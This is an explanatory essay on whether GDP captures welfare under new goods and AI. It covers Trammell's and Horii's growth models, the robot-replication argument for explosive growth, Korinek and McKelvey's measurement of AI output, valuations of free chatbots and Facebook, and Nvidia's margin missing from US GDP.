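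Real GDP does track welfare under certain conditions, which Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, sets out. Everyone must have the same preferences, and those preferences must be homothetic, which means that people keep the same budget shares as they grow richer, if relative prices do not change. Economists can then write utility *U* so that doubling the quantity of every good doubles *U*. Let *s*ᵢ be the share of spending on good *i*, *g*ᵢ the growth of its quantity *x*ᵢ, and *U*ᵢ the utility from one more unit. Prices are proportional to these marginal utilities, because otherwise people would gain by buying more of one good and less of another. When people consume everything they produce, real GDP growth is

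Σ *s*ᵢ*g*ᵢ = Σ (*U*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / *U*) *g*ᵢ = growth of *U*

The first step uses the fact that the terms *U*ᵢ*x*ᵢ add up to *U* for any function that scales in this way. Real GDP growth then equals the growth of utility. Since utility depends only on what people consume now, which good became plentiful first doesn't matter.

Real preferences are not homothetic. A starving person spends nearly all their money on food, while a billionaire spends a tiny fraction. Real GDP therefore generally depends on the order of events. Suppose that in the two-good economy good 1 had grown 22,000-fold first, and people had gained their 66 units of good 2 only afterwards. They would have ended up with the same goods and the same utility as in the first column of the table. But chained real GDP would have risen 1.5 million-fold instead of 78-fold, because all of good 1's growth would have happened while it made up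 all of spending.

Trammell's illustration uses food, whose output grows by 5 percent a year, and string quartets, whose output grows by 1 percent a year once they are invented. People can get only so much utility from either. As food becomes abundant, they spend a growing share of their money on quartets, and real GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent. If the quartets later disappear, real GDP is lower than if they had never existed, even though people have just as much food.

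GDP seems reliable because life is usually better in richer countries than in poorer ones, in booms than in recessions, and in recent centuries than in earlier ones. Trammell accepts all three patterns but points out that they do not show which of two possible futures would be better. Suppose a fixed number of researchers divide their efforts among *n* goods, and the productivity of each good grows by 5/*n* percent a year. Inventing more goods can then make people better off while lowering GDP growth. Even in this economy, countries with higher GDP would be more prosperous, and GDP and prosperity would rise together over time.

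New goods also limit what a better cost-of-living index could do. Hicks's method requires the income that would leave people equally well off without a good. In his talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell argues that this income may not exist. He imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. If the utility people can get from horses is limited, perhaps no number of horses would match a middle-class life with modern medicine and technology. A new kind of good can raise the limit on utility, while a loaf twice as big as the old one can't, because people could always have bought two loaves. When a new good raises the limit, no correction to the inflation rate makes the two societies comparable.

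### Is this just Baumol's cost disease?

Economists have long known that slow-growing industries can hold back average growth. A string quartet takes four musicians as long to play as it did in Haydn's time. As other work becomes more productive and wages rise, concerts become relatively more expensive and may take a growing share of spending. This is called Baumol's cost disease. The physicist Jess Riedel, replying to Trammell, argued that the two-good example was basically the same effect and had little to do with new goods or automation.

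In Riedel's version, good 2 is available from the beginning, and its productivity always grows more slowly than that of good 1. Nobody buys good 2 until they have plenty of good 1. Then spending shifts to good 2 and GDP growth falls towards its slower rate, although nobody has invented anything and productivity growth has not changed in either industry. Riedel concluded that the slowdown comes from the shape of the utility function, and that AI is no more likely to trigger it than earlier technology was, so the past remains a reasonable guide. Riedel expected rapid GDP growth after advanced AI as long as some people have unlimited ambitions, such as exploring the Andromeda galaxy.

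Trammell agreed that the mechanism was Baumol's, and he and Charles Jones later presented the string quartets under that name. But people who cite Baumol against explosive growth usually mean that some task can only be done by humans, whereas in Trammell's example growth slows even though machines do everything. He also denied that the timing would be a coincidence, since the technology that automates existing work may also be what makes new products possible. After 25 years of 30 percent growth, the economy would be roughly a thousand times as large, and no one knows how people that rich would divide their spending between new products and more of the old ones.

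Riedel is right that the result does not require an invention. Which goods people will want and how fast their output will grow remain empirical questions. Output of new goods could also grow faster than average and raise GDP growth. Trammell wrote in 2025 that he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the boost from automation.

His 2026 essay goes further, with a model in which no good is permanently slow. Each good becomes easier to make at an accelerating rate until it is free, and some become free later than others. People take all they want of the free goods and spend their money on those that will become free within the next year. For a good that is *i* years from being free, the share of spending is proportional to −4*i* ln *i*, and output grows at a rate of −1/(*i* ln *i*). The product is 4 for every *i* between 0 and 1, so real GDP grows at a constant 400 percent a year.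 The 400 percent figure depends on the choice of time unit, but the growth rate never rises, even though the output of every good eventually explodes. Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open unlimited digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, and readers spend their money on new books instead.

### Robots that build robots

The main argument that real GDP would explode starts from the assumption that robots can make everything, including more robots. If there are *K* robots and each can build *A* robots a year, or other goods of equal value, output is *AK*. If the economy saves a fraction *s* of its output and uses it to build robots, the number of robots grows by *sAK* a year, a rate of *sA*. With a saving rate of 20 percent and robots that can each build two robots a year, output grows by 40 percent a year, less the share of robots that wears out. This growth doesn't require technological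 progress, but if progress also raises *A*, growth accelerates.

Trammell notes that an octopus can produce 250,000 offspring in a year and treats this as a lower bound on how high *A* could physically go. Even with a saving rate of 20 percent, that implies growth more than a million times faster than today's. He finds the argument powerful, but it treats output as a single good, which is safe only if preferences are homothetic. If people shift their spending towards goods made by machines that multiply slowly, real GDP will grow more slowly than the robot population as a whole. In other cases, it could grow faster.

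Trammell gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply permanently limits GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold. His candidates include natural resources, beaches, historical artefacts and the human touch. Some of these limits depend on what counts as economic activity. A ban on renting out beaches or on human labour would remove them from GDP and let measured growth explode, although it would make people worse off. In the other two-thirds of cases, he gives a one in four chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate. Together, these estimates imply about a one in two chance that growth never exceeds ten times today's rate (1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3).

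The usual threshold for explosive growth is about 30 percent a year, ten times today's rate of about 3 percent. Trammell therefore gives about even odds that real GDP growth will cross it. If machines automate everything, his middle 50 percent range for peak growth runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate. These are personal guesses, and they don't imply even odds that AI will transform the economy, because in some of his slow-growth scenarios robots multiply very quickly but new goods keep the explosion from showing up in GDP.

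### Steady growth without exponential progress

Real GDP can also grow exponentially when nothing else does. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii 2023) describes an economy that introduces the same number of new products every year. Each product improves quickly at first and then ever more slowly. As it becomes cheaper, people spend less of their money on it and more on newer products, so the weights in real GDP keep shifting to products that are still improving quickly. If such products always made up a fifth of spending and their output grew by 10 percent a year, while the output of everything else stayed constant, real GDP would grow by 2 percent a year forever.

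In Horii's basic model, the long-run growth rate is

*g* = *β*(*ψ* − *ε*)/(1 − *ε*)

where *β* is the rate at which productivity improves for a brand-new product, *ψ* measures how far past improvements help with later ones, and *ε* is the price elasticity of demand. The formula requires *ψ* to be greater than *ε*. One of his numerical examples sets *β* at 4 percent, *ψ* at 0.9 and *ε* at 0.8, which gives growth of 2 percent a year. Standard growth theories need *ψ* to be exactly 1, so that products improve at a constant percentage rate. With *ψ* below 1, no product's quantity or quality grows exponentially in the long run, and the number of products rises along a straight line. A steady curve of real GDP is therefore weak evidence of exponential progress in any particular technology.

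GDP can still understate the gains. In Horii's model, measured growth is lower than growth in money-metric utility, the income people would need at the old prices, with only the old goods, to be as well off as they are now. The statistics miss part of the surplus from each new product, as Hausman argued. After enough time, no income would be enough, because no quantity of the old goods, such as horses, could make people as well off. But Horii also considers products that lose their appeal because newer ones exist, as in fashion. If this change in tastes is the only reason old products lose their appeal, real GDP keeps growing while utility at each moment stays constant in the long run. Measured growth is faster when people tire of old products faster.

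### Measuring welfare without a price index

In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) try to measure living standards in a way that avoids these problems. They use the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life is $10 million, the total they would pay to prevent one expected death. Someone who dies loses all the utility of their remaining life, including whatever they would have got from new goods, better health or greater freedom. The value of a statistical life is therefore the utility of a person's remaining life divided by the utility of one more dollar.

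No one can observe the utility of a dollar directly, but people's saving reveals how it changes. They save until a dollar spent today is worth as much to them as a dollar plus interest spent later. This gives the formula

growth of lifetime utility = growth of the value of a statistical life + rate of time preference − interest rate

where the rate of time preference measures how much people discount utility merely because it comes later. All the data can be in current dollars, so the calculation needs no price index.

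In preliminary slides from March 2026, Trammell and Jones estimate that the value of a statistical life in the United States grew by 6.0 percent a year from 1940 to 2024. With time preference of 1 percent and an average interest rate of 4.7 percent, this implies that lifetime utility grew by 2.3 percent a year, or about sevenfold in total. A second estimate, which assumes that the value of a statistical life rises in line with income, gives a fivefold increase. Conventional calculations apply a fixed utility function to total consumption and give only about a doubling, because in that function extra consumption is worth less and less and new goods cannot raise the upper limit on utility. Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest people of his time, died of an infection in 1836, when no amount of money could buy an antibiotic.

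The fivefold figure depends heavily on the interest rate, because each additional percentage point takes a point off annual growth. The slides add 1 point to the interest rate on Treasury bills, which are short-term US government debt. If the right rate is 4 points above the Treasury bill rate, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even the sevenfold estimate includes a decline of 0.5 percent a year since 1980, or about a fifth in total. A decline is hard to believe for a period that brought the internet and the smartphone, and it suggests that the error in at least one of the three inputs is too large for the method to give a reliable result.

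## Looking for AI in the national accounts, 2025–2026

US growth has so far stayed far below any threshold for explosive growth. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Patrick McKelvey of the Bank of Canada tried to measure how much AI the country produces, to see how much the national accounts could be missing. They estimated data centres' electricity use, converted it into working hours for each type of AI chip, and multiplied the hours by rental rates. By their estimate, US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, growing about 2.4-fold each year. They had little data on what the chips were doing, so they assumed that half the computing went into training and research and half into inference (running finished models for users).

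### A price index for AI

AI companies charge business customers by the token, a fragment of a word. To build a price index, Korinek and McKelvey grouped models by their scores on benchmarks (standardised tests) and tracked the price of the cheapest model in each group on OpenRouter, a platform that sells access to many companies' models. The price of a token at a given level of performance fell 35-fold, or 97 percent, a year. But models' answers to benchmark questions got about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of an answer fell 16-fold (35 divided by 2.2), or 94 percent, a year. If spending rises 2.4-fold while the price falls 16-fold, the quantity rises about 39-fold.

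Training output grew more slowly. The amount of computing roughly tripled each year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds, so output grew about ninefold a year. Korinek and McKelvey averaged the two growth rates and concluded that total AI production grew about 24-fold a year. The choice of formula matters when growth is this fast, and a Fisher index with the same equal weights would give about 18-fold.

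The index measures economic value only if benchmark scores do. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that people often use powerful models for simple tasks. A company that only needs its emails summarised gains little from a model's ability to solve olympiad problems. But a model that fixes a bug no earlier model could fix is worth more than any number of failed attempts, so the index could err in either direction. The prices may also be unrepresentative. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that platforms like OpenRouter tend to serve sophisticated, heavy users of AI, who may be quicker than others to switch to a cheaper model. Even if the true price had only halved each year, though, output would have grown almost fivefold.

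Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP". They imagine that all data centres and AI laboratories are on an island, which imports electricity and human labour and sells AI services to everyone else. In 2025 the island produced $164 billion of AI services and $110 billion of training, and its imports cost $23 billion. That leaves about $250 billion, which is similar to the revenue of US airlines and a little under 1 percent of US GDP. The $164 billion is an assumption, set at 1.5 times the cost of the computing used for inference.

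Adjusted for quality, AI GDP grew about 27-fold a year. At 2023 prices, it would have reached $31 trillion in 2025, more than the whole US economy produces. Nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices, so estimates of total GDP growth need to give AI's growth rate a small and frequently updated weight.

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that these quality improvements would have added at most 2 percentage points to US real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. A rough calculation from their data gives similar figures. AI GDP was about 0.15 percent of US GDP in 2023 and 0.35 percent in 2024. A 27-fold increase in AI output adds 3.9 percent to GDP at 2023 prices and 0.3 percent at 2024 prices, and a Fisher index gives 2.1 percent. The same method gives about 5 percent for 2025. But the price of AI fell about 11-fold within each year, so much of the estimated growth comes from valuing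 new output at outdated prices. With continuously updated weights, the contributions shrink to about 0.8 points in 2024 and 1.8 points in 2025.

### Why most of it nets out

Even these smaller figures are based on the assumption that every improvement in AI reaches the final buyer. GDP counts only final goods and services, but much AI is an intermediate input, which a company uses up in making what it sells.

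Suppose a law firm sells households $1,000 of advice and pays an AI company $50 for help with research. The AI company adds $50 of value and the law firm $950, so GDP is $1,000, the price of the advice. A year later the same $50 buys 16 times as much AI. With a perfect price index, statisticians would record 16 times as much output from the AI company, but also 16 times as much input into the law firm, and the two would cancel. Real GDP rises only if households get more or better legal advice, or if the firm needs fewer staff and the people it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

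GDP directly counts some AI, including household subscriptions, exports, and research and development, which national accounts have treated as investment since an international revision in 2008. A better price index for AI would raise real GDP through these channels. Companies use the rest to produce legal advice, software and other things, and the important prices there are those of the products they make.

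The older problem of quality change also applies here. If a law firm gives better advice for the same fee, the price index will probably show no change.

Software prices have risen recently, and Carollo and colleagues think that new AI features may be part of the reason. Unless statisticians subtract the value of those features from the price increase, they count the improvement in quality as inflation.

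Official surveys are little help in tracing these effects. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) note that statistical agencies do not collect data on which AI services companies buy, and that much AI is built into products such as search engines and office software. They compare AI to the steam engine. If input-output tables had existed at the time, they would have recorded more engines and more cotton but not the rise of the factory.

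Korinek and McKelvey accept the earlier finding that mismeasurement was real but too small to explain the productivity slowdown. They do not claim that mismeasurement of AI is large enough today to change the headline figures materially. They are concerned with the future. Better chips and free internet services made people more productive or their leisure more enjoyable, so the gains were limited by human time and attention. AI may replace human labour, first in office work and later, with better robots, in physical work, which would remove that limit. They expect people to start comparing the price of AI with human wages instead of with the price of last year's AI. The price of AI might then fall less quickly, and growth in AI capacity would show up in GDP much more directly.

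This argument gives good reason to think AI could affect the economy much more than chips did, but less reason to think statisticians would miss the effect. If AI did the work of millions of accountants and the extra output sold at recorded prices, GDP would rise. A large measurement gap would also require errors in measuring the prices of what AI produces. Such errors could easily occur if, for example, a statistical agency treated a cheap AI accountant as a different service from a human one and linked it into the price index without counting the saving.

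### Free chatbots

Households also use a lot of AI for free. Coyle and Poquiz cite estimates that ChatGPT had about 15.5 million standard subscribers and 400 million weekly users in 2025, so around 96 percent of users paid nothing. National accounts record no household spending on the free service, and Hausman's method cannot value it.

*GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025) proposes a measure that adds the benefits of free and new goods to GDP. The researchers estimate these benefits by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a product. In their main experiment, 2,885 American Facebook users each chose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a payment that varied at random from $1 to $1,000. Participants had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers told them that they would carry out the choice of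 one person in every 200, and checked whether those people stayed off Facebook.

The median user wanted $42.17 a month to give up Facebook, or $506 a year. Multiplied by 202 million American users, that comes to $102 billion, about 0.5 percent of US GDP in 2017. Spread over the years since 2003, the year before Facebook launched, it adds about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth.

A second method uses a reservation price, as Hicks suggested, and gives an addition to growth of 0.11 points. That estimate depends heavily on how the researchers extend the demand curve. They drew a straight line through the responses, leaving out the $1 and $1,000 offers, and got a reservation price of $2,152 a year in 2003 dollars. Including those offers raises the reservation price to $8,126 and the addition to nearly 0.4 points. If the reservation price is only twice the median valuation, the addition is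 almost zero. An earlier draft, *The Digital Economy, GDP and Consumer Welfare*, put Facebook's contribution at nearly 0.5 points a year.

A lottery in a Dutch university laboratory was used to estimate the value of smartphone cameras. Each participant named the smallest payment they would accept to go without their phone's cameras for a month. If a randomly drawn price was higher than that figure, a selected participant received the random price and had to stop using the cameras. Naming a false figure could not raise the payment, so participants did best by answering honestly. The results imply that better smartphones added about 0.63 percentage points a year to growth in welfare, although people in one laboratory are a narrow basis for such a large number.

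Cameras also show how GDP can fall while people gain. Suppose someone used to buy a $200 camera and a $300 phone, and now buys a $300 phone with an equally good camera. Spending falls by $200, though the buyer has lost nothing. An accurate quality adjustment would record a fall in the price of phones, but the BLS did not begin hedonic adjustment of smartphones until January 2018.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to generative AI in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asking American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a sum between $1 and $500. In March 2026 the average valuation was $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year across 115 million users. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The average valuation fell slightly after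 March, so the increase since then came from new users.

These answers were hypothetical, since nobody had to give anything up. The average also depends on a few enthusiasts. The median user wanted only $11.40 a month in March. Using the median, as the Facebook calculation did, would give a value for AI chatbots of about $16 billion a year instead of $172 billion. The larger figure may be too low, because 12 percent of users refused even $500 and the calculation counts no value above that amount. But almost half of users also use AI at work, and some of the value they put on it may already appear in GDP as higher output.

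Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the surplus grew by $67 billion in the year to July 2026, or about 0.2 percent of US GDP. That is a substantial gain from one kind of product, but it would not turn ordinary growth into explosive growth.

### Nvidia's missing profits

The accounts also have a gap unrelated to new goods or price indexes. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) calculates that they understated US growth over the previous year by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the value that Nvidia adds to its chips. Nvidia designs the chips in the United States, but foreign contractors manufacture them and foreign companies build them into servers.

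In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made in Taiwan and sells it for $40,000 to a foreign server maker. An American data centre then buys it, inside a server, for $50,000. The correct entries are $50,000 of investment, $50,000 of imports and $30,000 of exports, because Nvidia added $30,000 of value in the United States. But the chip never leaves an American port, so customs officials record no export. Nobody pays Nvidia separately for its designs, so no export of intellectual property appears either. Investment and imports cancel, so the chip adds nothing to measured GDP when it should add $30,000.

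The Bureau of Economic Analysis told Epoch AI that customs documents do not cover such sales and that it has no other source for them. Taiwan's statisticians correctly leave Nvidia's margin out of their own GDP, so it is missing from world GDP as well. The margin does appear in US gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and taxes and should in theory equal GDP. But gross domestic income has other errors larger than the margin, and in early 2026 it was 0.9 percent below GDP.

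Epoch AI used Nvidia's US operating income, roughly $120 billion in 2025 or about 0.4 percent of US GDP, as a proxy for the missing value, so the 0.3 points is an approximation. The error affects growth only while the missing value is rising as a share of output. If Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially, the gap could approach 2 points a year by the end of 2028, but that assumes the boom continues at its current pace for more than two years.

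The rest of the import effect is correct accounting. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) describes how imported chips, servers and networking equipment offset part of the investment boom in the growth figures. Statisticians subtract imports because investment spending already includes them, not because they reduce American production. According to Epoch AI, net imports of computing equipment have risen almost as fast as investment in it, so the two nearly cancel in GDP. A report by the consulting firm EY, cited by Epoch AI, found that generative AI had made only a modest contribution to GDP after allowing for this trade.

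### AI and productivity so far

Data-centre construction raises GDP whether or not anyone finds the AI useful, so evidence of a transformation would have to come from productivity. In November 2026 Carollo and three co-authors, all at the Federal Reserve, concluded from analysis mostly completed in June that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth still appeared small. US productivity growth had picked up in recent years, but they attributed most of the increase to factors that predated generative AI. They expect large and lasting effects eventually.

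Other economists already see an effect. Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author of the GDP-B research, pointed to revised data showing fewer new jobs alongside strong growth at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objects that the data are noisy and that spending on AI infrastructure could explain the growth. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas also read the revisions as a sign of gains from AI. Imas reported in March 2026 that the economist Jason Furman now agreed, but added that this was not the final word.

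Studies of companies and industries are also inconclusive. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed US executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that many companies used AI but few used it deeply. The executives believed AI had raised productivity by more than the measured gains. They might be too optimistic, or they might notice better products that sales figures do not capture. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, found that AI was associated with higher productivity, but the association weakened under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

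Errors in price indexes also affect these productivity figures, so the Federal Reserve economists' finding cannot rule out unmeasured gains. But it is hard to reconcile with a large transformation that has already happened, because that would also show up in employment, where they found small and mixed effects.

### What statisticians are changing

US national accounts have no separate line for AI. Under the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for compiling GDP, countries will record AI as a distinct type of software and treat data as an asset. This will make investment in AI easier to see, but it will not solve the price problem. Statisticians will generally value data by adding up its production costs. Coyle and Poquiz point out that the value of training data also depends on how good the resulting models are, which those costs do not reflect.

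The new standards also cover companies that, like Nvidia, design goods but outsource their manufacture. Countries should record these companies' overseas sales as exports of goods. The Bureau of Economic Analysis declined to adopt an earlier version of this rule in 2014, partly because it lacked the data. Critics had also objected that counting goods made abroad as American exports would undermine efforts to promote domestic manufacturing. Epoch AI suggests recording the profit margin as an export of intellectual property instead, although this would depart from the international rules.

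Statisticians can also publish supplementary accounts without changing GDP itself. The United Kingdom plans a thematic account for AI, which would bring together activity that the main accounts spread across many industries. Korinek and McKelvey propose something similar for the United States, starting with spending on AI computing and the capacity of the chips. They measure production through computing, so their figures include free chatbots, valued at the cost of running them. Changes to the main accounts will take longer. The Bureau of Economic Analysis took five years to implement the previous revision of the international standards.
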